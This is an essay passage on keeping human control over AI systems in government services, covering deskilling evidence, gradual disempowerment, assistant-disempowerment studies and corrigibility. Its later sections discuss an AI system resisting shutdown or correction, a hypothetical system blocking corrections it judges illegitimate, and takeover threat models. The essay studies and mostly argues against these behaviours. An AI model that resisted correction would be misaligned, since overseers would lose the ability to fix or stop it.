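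The conflict between choice and welfare is even harder to resolve when a choice mainly affects other people. A woman who insists on the same carer at eight every morning may leave a neighbour without one. Boston's parents stopped a timetable that would have given most high-school students a later start. With more options, they might have found a timetable that suited more families. But if they had still preferred the old times, the teenagers would have kept losing sleep because of a decision that other people were entitled to make.

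## Keeping people able to correct the system over the years

Boston could drop its new timetable because it still had the old one, which drivers, teachers and families knew how to follow. After ten years with the new one, going back would have been much harder. Besides having the legal power to correct a system, people have to notice the fault and keep the service running while the system is off.

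### How a department loses its off switch

Suppose a home-care department has 100 assessors who can set a funding level by hand, and it introduces software that does this for them. By law, the minister can suspend the software at any time. To save money, the department stops replacing assessors who leave. If 10 per cent of the remaining assessors leave each year, 59 are left after five years and 35 after ten.

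Staff who stay get out of practice, and their managers expect more from them because the software has made the work faster. A Knowledge at Wharton commentary describes this as a ratchet in private firms, in which each productivity gain becomes the new baseline, so employees hand more work to the software and their unused skills deteriorate.

Once only coded answers affect the funding level, as in Australia, assessors also have less reason to write the notes a person would need to decide the case.

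By then the minister has the same power on paper, but using it does much more harm. Suppose 1,000 people apply each week, and a fault gives 300 of them the wrong level. Each wrong level does 1,000 units of harm, and each application that nobody decides that week does 500. Officials who decide by hand get 10 per cent of cases wrong.

| Cases staff can decide by hand each week | Weekly harm if the faulty software stays on | Weekly harm if the minister suspends it |
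|---|---|---|
| 600 | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| 100 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

If staff can handle 600 cases, the minister should suspend the software. If they can handle 100, a minister who cares only about applicants should leave it on while engineers look for the fault, even though the software is wrong about three people in ten. The two choices are equally bad when staff can handle 500 cases. A department that falls below that number can no longer suspend the software over a fault of this size without harming applicants more than the fault does, and it may not find this out until the fault occurs.

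### What happens to skills and attention

The best evidence on fading skills comes from medicine, but it is sparse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, in which doctors inspect the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

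The clinics switched the software on or off according to the date, so the doctors still worked without it on some days. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study and suspects that over-reliance on the software was partly to blame.

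The software may not have been the cause. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as would tend to happen by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination also hardly changed, so the growths that doctors missed may have been mostly less dangerous ones.

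A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI software during colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software, and measured the share that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent with the software and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. However, some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, and the skill they gained over about two years of ordinary practice could have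 hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish loss may therefore have been temporary. It may also have been a loss of effort more than skill, if doctors used to the software's help looked less carefully on days without it. The difference matters to a department because people can start paying attention again in a week but may need years to relearn a skill. The Polish result also suggests that regular days without the software may not be enough to prevent such a loss.

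Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, studied effort more directly. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs and gave some of them, chosen at random, AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who took more time and were less likely to accept its choice automatically. The more experienced recruiters accounted for this effect. So when a department upgrades its software, its most experienced reviewers may check the output less carefully.

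In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024), Nicolas Spatola compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. According to his summary in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), people who received direct answers tended to rely on the software more over time. This reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors when the software later gave wrong guidance.

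Spatola thinks the same will happen to public officials, because time pressure and output targets make it sensible for them to accept the software's recommendations. This is plausible, but his 2026 article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and reports no measurements of officials at work. The case that officials lose the ability to correct a system therefore rests mostly on evidence from doctors, recruiters and people using chatbots. A department could get better evidence cheaply by testing its own staff before it introduces the software and every year afterwards.

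### Whether institutions look after people they do not need

The same process could affect whole institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People have some direct control over institutions, such as through voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's contributions. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and firms need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to keep people satisfied.

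In home care, a government that wanted to cut everybody's support unfairly would once have needed hundreds of assessors to do it. Some would have objected, told a journalist or interpreted the rules generously. With software, it needs a few engineers. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to worsen losses in others. For example, firms that employ few people could use their wealth to influence politics, and governments that rely on those firms for revenue would have less reason to listen to voters. They think the loss could become effectively irreversible.

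*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formalizes the worry for AI that wants resources people have and does not care about people. Legal rights protect people only as long as the AI's dependence on them, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources people need. If people need 10 units, dependence is worth 6 and the AI would lose 7 in a conflict, the total is 13 and the rights hold. If dependence falls to zero, the total is only 7 and they no longer hold. This concerns AI with aims of its own, so it does not apply to a funding formula, but a government that no longer needed its citizens might reason similarly.

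Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument leaves out how people would react. In such scenarios, he says, every feedback makes the problem worse, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In practice, people form opinions about a technology, organise and sometimes stop it. Cases that support him include Boston, where parents stopped a timetable, and Poland, where the government scrapped its profiling of the unemployed. But Jedlička also expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause social upheaval before it arrives. Opposition, however, can remove a system only if the service can run without it.

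*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, says that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because an institution loses some of its capacity to judge each time it bypasses people, until they still have their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise to contest a decision. This argument is theoretical and concerns government around 2049, but the minister with staff for only 100 cases is already in that position.

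It is also unclear how much institutions' treatment of people ever depended on needing them. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and on disabled people who will never work, such as the applicants for home care. A defender of the argument could reply that these people vote and have children who work, and that today's workers expect to grow old. No country has yet stopped needing most of its workers, so both explanations fit the facts so far.

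*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a more practical test. The danger comes when people permanently lose the means to change objectives, rules and who is in charge. People have always delegated decisions, and depending on somebody else does not by itself make them powerless. By this test, a country could automate nearly all its home-care decisions and still be safe, as long as it could realistically stop.

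### People and their personal assistants

Two members of Kulveit's team also worked on *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which looked for signs that individuals were being disempowered in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The researchers had language models rate conversations for the risk that a person would come to believe something false, let the AI make moral judgements for her, or hand over decisions that should reflect her own values. Some users, for example, asked Claude for the exact wording of messages to a partner and apparently sent them unchanged.

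The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation seldom shows what a person went on to think or do. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The two other risks were severe in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, around 5 per cent for health, and below 1 per cent for software development. Signs that harm had occurred were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, a person seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent, someone had acted against their own values, for example by sending an AI-written message they later regretted.

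In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when people had acted on the AI's advice or moral judgement and showed signs of regretting it. They stayed above average when people had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The share of risky conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in who chose to leave ratings.

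Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested the assistants instead of observing their users. They gave 25 language models 3,000 simulated requests covering six behaviours:

- asking clarifying questions
- not steering people away from their own values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- keeping social boundaries

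In one kind of test, a user under stress asks the model to make a major life decision for her and says she will act on its answer. Another language model scores the reply out of ten, deducting points for specific faults.

The models' support for human agency was low to moderate overall, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting users' values. In those tests, a user had an unusual priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicted with a conventional one, such as money, and the model lost points for pushing her towards the conventional one. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the benchmark simply to rank models, because people disagree about what supports agency. For example, an experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question.

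These studies provide little direct evidence about government. A person who dislikes an assistant can stop using it, but an applicant can't choose a different funding algorithm. An official who asks a chatbot what to decide is more like the users in the study, but a bad answer harms the applicant, so the official may never have reason to regret it. Sharma and colleagues also analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether anyone became more dependent over the years.

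Their finding about ratings is the most useful one for a public agency. If people give high marks to conversations that may weaken their judgement, a survey showing that officials like their software is no evidence that they still think for themselves, and the agency would have to test whether they do.

### Software that does not resist correction

Even a well-staffed department needs software that people can change or stop. A funding formula can't resist being changed, but an AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself might. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and three colleagues called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Most objectives would give a capable system some reason not to cooperate. A system whose objective is to prevent hospital stays, for example, would prevent fewer of them if it were turned off.

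Soares and colleagues wanted such a system to shut down when asked and not to deceive or manipulate people about the shutdown. They also wanted it to keep the shutdown mechanism working and to build the same properties into any new system it creates. They examined a method that offsets the value lost by shutting down. If carrying on is worth 10 on the system's objective and shutting down is worth 0, the builders add 10 to the value of shutting down, so the system gains nothing by preventing or provoking a shutdown.

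But the system then has no reason to keep the button working either. If the button's wire breaks and repairing it would lower the system's score from 10 to 9, the system does better by leaving the wire broken, whether or not anybody later wants to press the button. The paper found no method that met all the requirements, and it left the problem open.

A corrigible system would accept correction even when it was sure the person was wrong. This is a stronger requirement than deference in the off-switch game, where a system defers only while it expects to learn something from a person's answer. Making human power the objective does not guarantee corrigibility, since Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might sometimes refuse to be paused.

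Companies that build language models mostly try to train them to accept human correction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may disagree and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction. Anthropic asks for this because training may have given the model bad values without anyone noticing, including the model. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outrank developers' instructions, which outrank users' instructions. It also tells models not to treat self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources as goals in themselves.

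These documents describe what the companies want and are not evidence of how the models behave. They also leave much of the power to correct a model with the company that made it. A department that runs home care on a company's model can change the instructions it gives the model or stop using it, but can't retrain it. If the company withdraws the version the department has tested, the service may change without any public decision. A government that wants to keep control would need a contract that guarantees notice of changes, continued access to the old version and time to test the new one.

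### When the wrong people hold the switch

A system that never resists correction will also accept it from a corrupt minister. Suppose he tells the department to cut care for people in districts that voted against him. Human assessors might refuse, but software that does whatever its controllers want would carry out the order by the next morning.

One reply is that a system can accept being shut down without obeying every order, so it could refuse to make the cuts and still let the minister switch it off. Anthropic's constitution takes this position. It notes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier or official might. The protection is limited because the minister could retrain the system, if he has access to it, or replace it with a more obedient one. The refusal would still delay him and might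 attract attention, which is much of what human refusals achieve.

A bolder reply is to let the system resist corrections that it judges illegitimate, but the case for this depends on an error rate that nobody could be confident of. Suppose that 95 of every 100 attempted corrections are proper and 5 are abuses, and the system misjudges 10 per cent of each. It would block 9.5 proper corrections and 4.5 abuses, so resistance would look worthwhile if an abuse did ten times as much harm as a blocked proper correction. But the true error rate could be much higher, since a system with bad values might sincerely judge every attempt to fix them illegitimate. If it succeeded in resisting, people would have no later chance to correct the mistake.

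A safer remedy is to divide control among people. For example, changing the system could require the agreement of two out of three bodies, such as the department, an independent regulator and a committee of parliament. If each has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to abuse the system, the chance that at least two do is about 0.7 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing to act on a genuine fault, the chance that at least two fail is 2.8 per cent. Both risks are lower than with a single controller, provided that the three bodies are independent. If the minister appoints all their members, the arrangement adds little protection.

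Any one of the three bodies could have the power to pause the system, while restarting or changing it would take two. The law would also have to specify what happens to people's support during a pause, because otherwise a hostile official could cut off care by pausing the system. Existing recipients could keep their current level of support while staff decide new cases by hand.

### Keeping a fallback, and what it costs

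In the earlier example, the department needs enough staff to decide 500 cases a week. If each assessor can decide ten, it needs 50 assessors. At $100,000 each, they would cost $5 million a year.

The officials could stay in practice by each deciding two real cases a week by hand, which would cover 100 of the 1,000 applications. If officials were wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the software in 5 per cent, this would cause about five extra mistakes a week, harming those applicants for the sake of a safeguard that protects everyone. The department could reduce the harm by running the software on the same cases and sending any disagreements to a second official. These comparisons would also help to reveal faults in the software, as long as the first official decides before seeing its answer.

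Whether the fallback is worth its cost depends on how likely a serious fault is. If a fault would do $60 million of harm without the fallback and $20 million with it, the fallback saves $40 million each time and pays for itself if such faults happen more than once every eight years on average. If the chance is 1 in 50 each year, the fallback saves an average of only $800,000 a year, and a planning system that maximised welfare would recommend removing it.

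*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that a system with a perfectly correct welfare objective may still place very little value on people's power to overrule it. People can lose control in this way without the competition between institutions that Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on. The paper compares the result to the benevolent power that Alexis de Tocqueville feared, which would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" and keep its subjects in perpetual childhood.

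The estimate of 1 in 50 is the weak point in the calculation. It probably comes from a few good years, and the fallback exists partly in case the estimate is wrong. Parliament therefore has good reason to set a legal minimum number of trained staff that the planning system must meet, instead of letting the system weigh the staff's cost against its other aims each year.

The department does not have to preserve every old skill. Sharma and colleagues do not think that people who have GPS lose any power when they can no longer navigate by the stars. But a navy has to plan for satellites failing, and the US Naval Academy began teaching celestial navigation again in 2015 after dropping it in the 1990s. In home care, few people would miss the ability to add up scores by hand, but the department should keep people who can visit an applicant, judge what she needs and explain the decision.

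An expiry date makes the system lapse unless parliament renews it, for example every four years. Supporters then have to win a vote to keep the system, rather than critics having to win one to remove it, and supporters can be required to show how it has performed. But suppliers may charge more for a contract that could end early, and a deadlocked parliament could let a good system lapse. An expiry date also works only if the service can continue without the system, because otherwise members of parliament will renew it whatever they think of it.

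A staged rollout helps to prevent that. The department could introduce the software in one district, compare the results with those elsewhere, and expand only if the results are good. It could also leave one of its ten districts on manual decisions for several years, which would preserve a group of experienced assessors and a fair comparison. If the software prevents 500 mistakes a year in each district, three years of waiting would leave 1,500 people in that district with wrong decisions. That is a serious drawback, so the length of the delay should depend on how much the department still has to learn. The department should also keep case records that a person can read without the software, which has a much smaller drawback.

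Regular drills would show whether these measures work. Once a year, the department could switch the software off in one district for two weeks, starting with cases that are not urgent, and count how many decisions the staff make and how many of them a later review finds wrong. If 50 applications go undecided each week and each does 500 units of harm, the drill does 50,000 units in total. A drill lasting one afternoon would do less harm, but it would mainly show that staff can make an effort when they know somebody is watching.

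A second kind of drill would leave the software on and plant errors in it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* argues that organisations should test people and AI together, because good average performance can hide rare but severe failures. Staff might perform well in ordinary weeks and still miss a fault that lowers every rural applicant's score.

A failed drill must also have consequences. If staff can decide only 300 cases a week when the law requires 500, the department could have six months to hire and train more people, and it would have to stop extending the software to new districts until it passed the drill. Without such a rule, the department would probably record the result and keep cutting staff.
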